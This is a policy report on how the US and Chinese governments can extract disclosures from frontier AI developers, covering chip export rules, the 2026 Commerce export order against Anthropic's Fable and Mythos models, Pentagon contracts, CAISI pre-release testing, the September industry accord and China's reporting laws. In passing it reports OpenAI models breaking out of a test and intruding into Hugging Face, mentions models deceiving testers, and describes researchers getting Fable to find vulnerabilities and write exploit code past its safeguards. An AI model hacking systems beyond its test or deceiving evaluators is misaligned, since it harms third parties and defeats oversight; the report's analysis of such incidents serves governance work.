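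None of this happened, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to start, that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American allies had opposed the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

In January 2026 the US administration set its own conditions for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to judge licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the new policy (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter must report how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers and show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Before each export, an independent American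 laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

The exporter must also describe the Chinese buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. It must list any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran or several other states. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not give undisclosed users model weights trained on the chips without the bureau's agreement, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026).

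American officials can thus learn which Chinese firms use a cluster of H200s without any declaration from Beijing. The information is second-hand, since the buyer tells the exporter, who tells the bureau. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warned exporters that a buyer's assurances may not protect them if other evidence suggests the assurances are false. China learns nothing about American developers from this arrangement.

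The bureau extended this approach in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that requires a licence for chips anywhere if they are going to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to firms with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts American-owned buyers there if the exporters file reports. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the drafting to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which had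 also proposed the incident channel to China.

All these conditions apply to chip sellers and data centres. In June 2026 the government treated access to a model itself as an export. It had to do this to use export law against a developer that trains its models at home.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to find and fix software flaws. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

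What happened next is disputed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this claim and Anthropic's position that the technique exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. This is a notice that one company now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

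This restriction went much further. Anthropic needed an individual licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

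Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the directive, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the problem.

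Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. In its own tests, the company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

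On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the order for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter, which Reuters saw, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

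### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the bureau send a letter requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

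The regulation does not fit the order well because it concerns particular users in particular countries, while the order covered Canadian lawyers as well as Russian intelligence officers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds.

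Using a model remotely may not be an export at all. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power.

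Commerce could reply in two ways. It could argue that giving a rival access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the rival can copy much of the model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Skilled engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export. Commerce could also argue, in a reply Rozenshtein discusses, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

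The government's procedure was disputed, as was its legal theory. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but is-informed letters do not need their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

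The missing review matters to states that have received American promises, because Commerce could act without the approval of the State Department, which would normally consider how an order will look to allies.

Anthropic never challenged the order in court. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The order's withdrawal a week later let the government argue that there was nothing left to decide. The critics seem to have the better case on remote access, because the bureau's published opinions support them. But a weakness in the order's legal basis is not much help to a company that has 90 minutes to comply and faces criminal penalties if it misjudges the law.

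The November chip rule avoids the difficulty because its licence requirement applies to the chips in a data centre, which are physical goods the bureau already controls, rather than to each customer's remote session. Morrison Foerster still calls some of the bureau's assertions about past remote-access arrangements contestable.

### What the order achieved

Within hours, the June order stopped a leading American developer from offering its best model. No other federal power over AI has worked as fast. Foreign governments that doubt Washington can control its AI companies now have some evidence that it can, at least when those companies sell to the public.

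The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the order did not forbid Americans to use the models. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If Anthropic becomes able to identify its foreign users, a similar order might cut them off and leave the model available to Americans, which would do little to reassure Chinese officials.

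The order also did not require Anthropic to disclose anything. The government got its information from Amazon, from its own tests, and from what Anthropic offered to get its models back. Anthropic published its promises in more detail than Lutnick gave in his three points. It promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them about significant ways around those safeguards, and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them. It made these promises only to the US government and described them without deadlines. If Anthropic breaks one, Lutnick's obvious remedy is to restore the ban.

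Bargaining with one company also leaves out the others. OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face weeks later, was not a party to Anthropic's settlement. Even Anthropic's promise to report "malicious activity" seems to concern people who misuse its models and might not cover a model that escapes a test on its own. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process that Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. That threat may well make firms more open, but other states cannot know what any firm has agreed to, since the public learned the contents of Lutnick's letters largely from journalists who had seen copies. Days after the executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the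 US Government Restricts it*.

Foreign users had more reason to feel alarmed than reassured. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. The partial release of 26 June went only to American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the ban covered its foreign staff too. Foreign testers are among the few people who could confirm an American claim that a model is safe, and the order shut them out while the two sides were arguing about safety.

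The government could fairly answer that foreign hospitals and banks also gain when foreign criminals lose a hacking tool. That argument depends on how dangerous the Amazon technique was. If Anthropic's tests are right, the criminals could have used other models, and it was mainly the defenders who lost out.

### A standing duty to report

Commerce could use the same power more predictably by publishing conditions for all frontier developers. A developer could serve foreign customers without individual licences as long as it filed certain reports. Without that general permission, it would need a licence for each foreign customer, which no company with millions of users could manage. The November rule already does this on a small scale by exempting American-owned buyers in five countries from licensing in return for reports. The US government has also long attached conditions to operating licences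 for imaging satellites.

The reports the bureau collects now would have to change to be useful to other states. A developer could file each incident report in two versions, a full one for American officials and a short one giving the affected country, the date, the type of system and whether the danger has passed. The licence condition would include the developer's advance consent for Washington to send the short version abroad, so that officials would not have to negotiate with the company's lawyers during an emergency. The condition could also require a summary of pre-release tests, checked by an outside laboratory, as the bureau already requires for H200s.

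The 2018 Act might support such a condition better than it supports the June letter. Its stated purposes include restricting exports where necessary to fulfil the country's "declared international obligations". If the United States formally promised to notify China of serious incidents, Commerce could argue that the reports were needed to keep that promise. The September statement on the incident channel is probably too loose to count as such an obligation. Commerce would still need clear authority over remote access, from Congress or a court.

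Developers would not expect Commerce to shut down a service with hundreds of millions of users worldwide because a report was four days late, so enforcement would need a milder penalty. The Act also allows civil fines of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Officials could plausibly impose fines of that size for a late report.

The largest gap would be models that a developer has not released, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because the developer does not export them to customers. But export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to that person's home country, and Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest case of controlled technology. Many researchers at American developers are foreign, so the Commerce Department could let them work on unreleased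 models on condition that the company reports serious incidents involving those models.

Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff from the weights could exclude some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model, and could drive talent away over time. The Diffusion Rule exempted permanent employees of firms from the United States and its close partners. A reporting condition would bar nobody unless the company failed to report, but the possibility of being barred might still worry researchers deciding where to work. Commerce would also have to rebuild the legal basis for such a condition, because the November rule deleted the export classification for model weights.

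### Open models and foreign suppliers

Export rules generally do not cover published technology, so a developer that lets anyone download its weights needs no licence and would owe no reports under one. The Diffusion Rule left published weights uncontrolled and also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone released a stronger open one.

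The June dispute showed that open-weight and closed models may differ little in ability. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable and wrote the same exploit code. The four House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted. A duty that applied only to closed American models would give customers who dislike the extra scrutiny a reason to choose models whose makers report nothing to the US government. It might even encourage an American developer to publish a model's weights to escape the duty, although few would give away their most valuable product for that reason.

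The United States has more leverage over chips than over models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence. The bureau has no similar authority over a model that a Chinese company trained on Chinese chips. To limit the use of Chinese chips, the Diffusion Rule required validated data-centre operators to show that they did not depend on advanced ones.

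Cutting off foreign users makes other suppliers more attractive to them. A European bank that lost Fable for 18 days has good reason to keep another supplier ready, and Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's open models. If enough foreign customers leave, an American developer will have less business abroad to lose, so the threat of a licence requirement will matter less to it. A duty to file reports carries much less of this risk, because foreign customers would keep their access.

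## What can government contracts and security partnerships make AI developers disclose?

A government can also get information from AI developers by agreement. It can require disclosure in a contract to buy a firm's AI, ask the firm to lend a model for testing, or ask the firm's chief executive to sign a public, legally unenforceable promise. American officials tried all three in 2026.

### Disclosure as a condition of sale

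Contracts can require firms to report things that no statute covers. Under clause 7012 of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, a defence contractor that discovers a cyber incident on a system holding sensitive defence information must report it within 72 hours. The contractor must keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, on request, give officials the access they need for a forensic examination. The Pentagon may share the information with outside organisations whose work the incident could affect.

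The clause protects the Pentagon's own data, so OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would not have triggered it unless the machines involved held some of that data. But the Pentagon could also require an AI supplier to notify it whenever any of the supplier's models enters someone else's computers without permission, including models that the Pentagon does not use. If a supplier hid an incident, the government could cancel the contract.

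Civilian agencies ask for much less. In December 2025 the White House budget office told them to obtain a few basic documents from anyone selling them a large language model, including the seller's acceptable use policy and a model card, which is a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model. Large developers already publish most of these documents. The guidance carried out Trump's order against "woke AI", which told officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

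The US government will have more chances to set terms as it buys more AI. A recent White House memorandum sets deadlines for securing, buying and deploying AI across the military and intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. How much a developer will concede depends on how much it wants the sale, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic in early 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

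In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop either limit. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, that the law already restricted both, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

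On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day. The formal designation followed in early March and kept defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

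Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation and Trump's ban. She thought Anthropic would probably prove that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon's position. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case. After the rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the Pentagon could still exclude it. In June The National (2026) contrasted the administration's stated commitment to deregulation with its treatment of Anthropic.

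The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. In February 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the full $200 million, even if paid in one year, would have been about 1.4% of that. The designation threatened far more revenue, because many of Anthropic's customers also sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

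The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, but a developer that objected to a disclosure clause would face the same choice. Some firms would sign, as OpenAI did with the Pentagon. The government would then receive reports only from the firms that signed, although a model from any of the firms could break into a foreign hospital's computers. Punishing a firm that refused might bring it back, but the courts may not allow that.

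Judge Lin's reasoning also matters for transparency. Outsiders know about the disputed limits largely because Anthropic argued for them in public. Chinese officials could read that the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons. This was almost nine months before Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep a human involved in major military operations. If developers conclude that discussing their contracts publicly will hurt them, foreign governments will learn less about how the American military uses AI.

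### Lending a model for testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, first announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI entered their agreements in May 2026.

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and carry out joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the models could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of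 them on models that were still unreleased.

Officials therefore see unreleased models in a form that no American law requires developers to show them. But NIST announced no duty to report incidents and no power to delay a release. OpenAI had worked with CAISI under such an agreement for almost two years when its models broke into Hugging Face, yet Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI understood its role. Testing shows officials what a model can do when they examine it, but they would learn what it had already done inside the company only if someone there told them.

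Trump added a second testing arrangement on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several departments to build a classified benchmarking process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then:

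- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for the review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Commerce's testing centre has no stated role, although the departments must consult the head of its parent institute. The order also bars officials from using this section to impose compulsory licensing or approval of AI models. This protection is limited because the government can still use other laws, as Commerce did ten days later with its export order to Anthropic.

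The White House met its August deadline for the framework but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on it described some of the terms to journalists. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, officials must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which staff can access it and log everyone who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

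An agency that reviews nearly finished models can learn what a product could do to a bank, but it learns less about accidents during training or internal use, where the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions began.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a pledge at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump posted it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) counted fewer than 400 words. Each company promised to:

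- adopt "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that its models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways"
- give the staff who oversee those controls enough authority to do so
- hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- set up a committee of its board to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports

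The companies' own executives wrote much of the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at the state dinner for Xi. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch where the others agreed the accord, but neither company signed.

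Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. They noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the pledge as a move towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

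The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and accepted some. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

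None of the four promises obliges a company to send an audit to the government, publish it or report an incident to anyone outside. The auditors answer to the companies' boards. Still, auditing may be the most promising part of the accord for other states. Foreign investors rely on the audited accounts of American companies without seeing the ledgers, because auditors apply published standards and risk penalties if they approve false accounts. If AI developers published their auditors' conclusions and the standards behind them, a Chinese official could read both without waiting to hear from a diplomat. For now, the companies are setting their own minimum standards.

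### Secrets shared with one government

A government may find it harder to pass on information it received in confidence. Under the June order, developers can attach nondisclosure and intellectual-property conditions to the access they give. The benchmarks are classified, and the scores may have to stay secret too, because a score can reveal what the testers look for. In the exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent expects, American officials could describe the steps of their review to Beijing, but they would have to declassify the benchmark before explaining what a passing score means.

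The US government has not decided how much to tell its allies about its AI framework. It will show the framework only to participating companies, so allies do not know how it works, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

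The NSA's role makes this harder still. The agency is well placed to judge whether a model is dangerous because it knows more than almost anyone about attacking computer systems, but it also spies on China. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept its word that an American model was harmless, and the NSA would have good reason not to show them its evidence.

Two sets of discoveries about cryptography show the difference that secrecy makes. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the American standards. Experts in Beijing could read Anthropic's paper and reach their own conclusion.

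Anthropic and OpenAI handled other findings, about codes now in use, differently, telling the US government about the weaknesses without publishing them. Officials then urged organisations to move faster to newer codes, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from the lattice work, so it evidently knew something about them. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

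In their reply of 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. When the task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December, both sides repeated the government's assessment of the threat, The Jerusalem Post reported.

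Secrecy is easy to defend here, because publishing a weakness in a code that banks still use would help thieves until every bank had replaced the code. But other states received only a reassurance and some advice, and they could check neither. The Chinese government might see little difference between a small research team that answers to the NSA and a codebreaking programme. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it knows about or keep them for its own spies, and the NSA runs the secretariat. The published charter for this process allows agreements with outside partners to limit what the government discloses. A developer that reports a flaw in confidence may therefore reduce the chance that others affected by the flaw hear about it.

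In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If that is right, the United States gains only a little time by keeping such findings from China. It might gain more by telling Chinese officials which kinds of code to replace first, without describing the attack.

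### The case for voluntary arrangements

The first advantage of voluntary arrangements is speed. CAISI carried out its 40 evaluations while Congress passed no AI testing law, and officials could revise the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI without asking Congress. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over.

Partnerships may also produce franker disclosure than rules backed by fines. A company that fears a fine will have its lawyers write the report and answer only the question asked. The developers who lent CAISI models without safeguards let testers find things that the companies might have missed. Officials have knowledge to offer in return. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, its expertise in nuclear, chemical and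 biological defence, or its secure computing facilities. A developer cannot easily tell whether its model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon unless someone who knows how to build one looks at the answers.

Voluntary programmes can also become compulsory later. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray saw "significant institutional architecture" behind the June order's voluntary form. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

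Critics reply, with some historical support, that firms can stop cooperating whenever it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to President Biden, including internal and external testing for dangerous abilities, which they said they intended to keep until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). No such federal regulations have followed. In 2026 five of these companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, were again promising to let outsiders examine their safety work.

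Firms may keep cooperating because they fear what would happen if they stopped. In May, people at leading laboratories told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). The export order against Anthropic a month later made that fear more reasonable. But a company that cooperates because of a threat might stop sharing if it expected the threat to end, for example under a friendlier president or after a court ruling in its favour.

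A foreign government may also not find out when a developer fails to follow through. Journalists would probably notice if a developer missed the accord's auditor deadline. But if the developer quietly stopped lending models under the unpublished August framework, Chinese officials would have no list of participants to check, and American officials might consider the departure too sensitive to mention.

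## Can China commit its AI firms more easily?

Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba also make most of China's leading AI models, so Beijing faces the same problem as Washington. Many people assume Beijing has the easier job, because a Chinese company can hardly sue a ministry as Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a security review, and it soon had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi gave up the listing within a year and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion.

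Beijing can punish AI companies, but it also needs rules that specify what they must report. China still had no national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin. The State Council, China's cabinet, had put an AI bill on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. On 3 November an official of the state planning commission promised to speed up a comprehensive law, along with safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI. Until that law passes, Beijing has to work with rules it wrote mainly for online content, data and network security.

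### What officials examine before a launch

Seven government bodies issued China's main rules on chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023, in translation), in July 2023. Much of the text concerns what a model tells the public. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator.

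Under AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a 2024 technical document, the assessment covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, from which it draws at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, beginning with political content and discrimination. None of the 31 concerns whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a new safety benchmark in July 2026, but it too addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

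In practice a company completes the assessment and filing before it opens a chatbot to the public, so officials see some information before release. The older algorithm registry, from 2022, lets a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. The regulator publishes a short description of each registered algorithm but keeps the company's self-assessment confidential.

Neither procedure applies to a model that stays inside the laboratory. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. An earlier draft also covered research and development, but the government narrowed it after companies and scholars objected, so Chinese firms have some influence over their regulators. A Chinese developer would not have to file anything under these rules before running a hacking test like the one in which OpenAI's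 models attacked Hugging Face.

Article 19 allows closer scrutiny of services that are already public. Inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. They must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential.

China may soon tighten its control over AI exports. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the list of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. Companies would have to register before exporting them, and could not export models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese law, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that,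 according to a social media account run by the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and the controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models over the internet.

Registration would let officials question a developer before its weights went abroad, much as an American export licence could. The ministries' stated concerns are data, sensitive uses and computing power. A developer could presumably address these concerns without showing that its model cannot escape a test.

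### Incident reports within four hours

Chinese deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are far shorter than the 15 days California gives AI developers to report an incident. The Chinese rules, translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, took effect in November 2025. Most network operators have four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office, which then has one hour to tell the national regulator. Operators have only one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure.

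If the cause is unclear, the first report can be brief, but the rest must follow within 24 hours. Reports should include the likely attackers and the weaknesses they exploited. The operator must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Regulators may waive or reduce penalties for a company that took proper precautions and reported properly, which resembles the safe harbour GovAI has proposed for American developers. They impose heavier penalties if a late or false report causes significant harm.

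The weakness is again the definition of an incident. An incident must harm networks, information systems or data and have an adverse effect on "the country, society, and economy", and only larger incidents count. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of personal information about more than a million citizens. If a Chinese model broke out of its test environment and damaged its developer's own network, the rules might apply. If it broke into a hospital's systems in Sydney, the harm would fall on another country, and the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The definition also leaves out a model that deceives its testers, because the deception harms no network.

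China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research organisation Concordia AI, the article commits the state to better risk monitoring but creates no binding duties for developers.

Where these rules leave gaps, officials can use the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect lawful rights, and Chinese officials have long denied that the law makes companies spy abroad. But a company that thought a request was unlawful would have little chance of getting a court to stop it.

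An intelligence officer could use China's National Intelligence Law to ask DeepSeek about an unreleased model, which no filing rule allows. The officer would first have to know that there was something to ask about. Article 7 also requires the company to keep secret what it learns about intelligence work, so the answer would be hard to use to reassure anyone abroad.

Beijing also has trouble coordinating its own agencies. Asia Society names at least eight Chinese bodies involved in AI policy, including the cyberspace regulator, the industry and foreign ministries, the state security ministry and the army. A notice to Washington might have to pass through several of them.

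### What may leave the country

Chinese law gives companies strong reasons not to deal directly with foreign governments. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and people in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Fines range from 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the authorities can close the business. The article does not mention scientific bodies such as the UK AISI, but a cautious company would probably ask for permission before sending its incident logs to one. Rules from 2021 also require makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid anyone to tell foreigners other than the product's maker about unpublished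 flaws.

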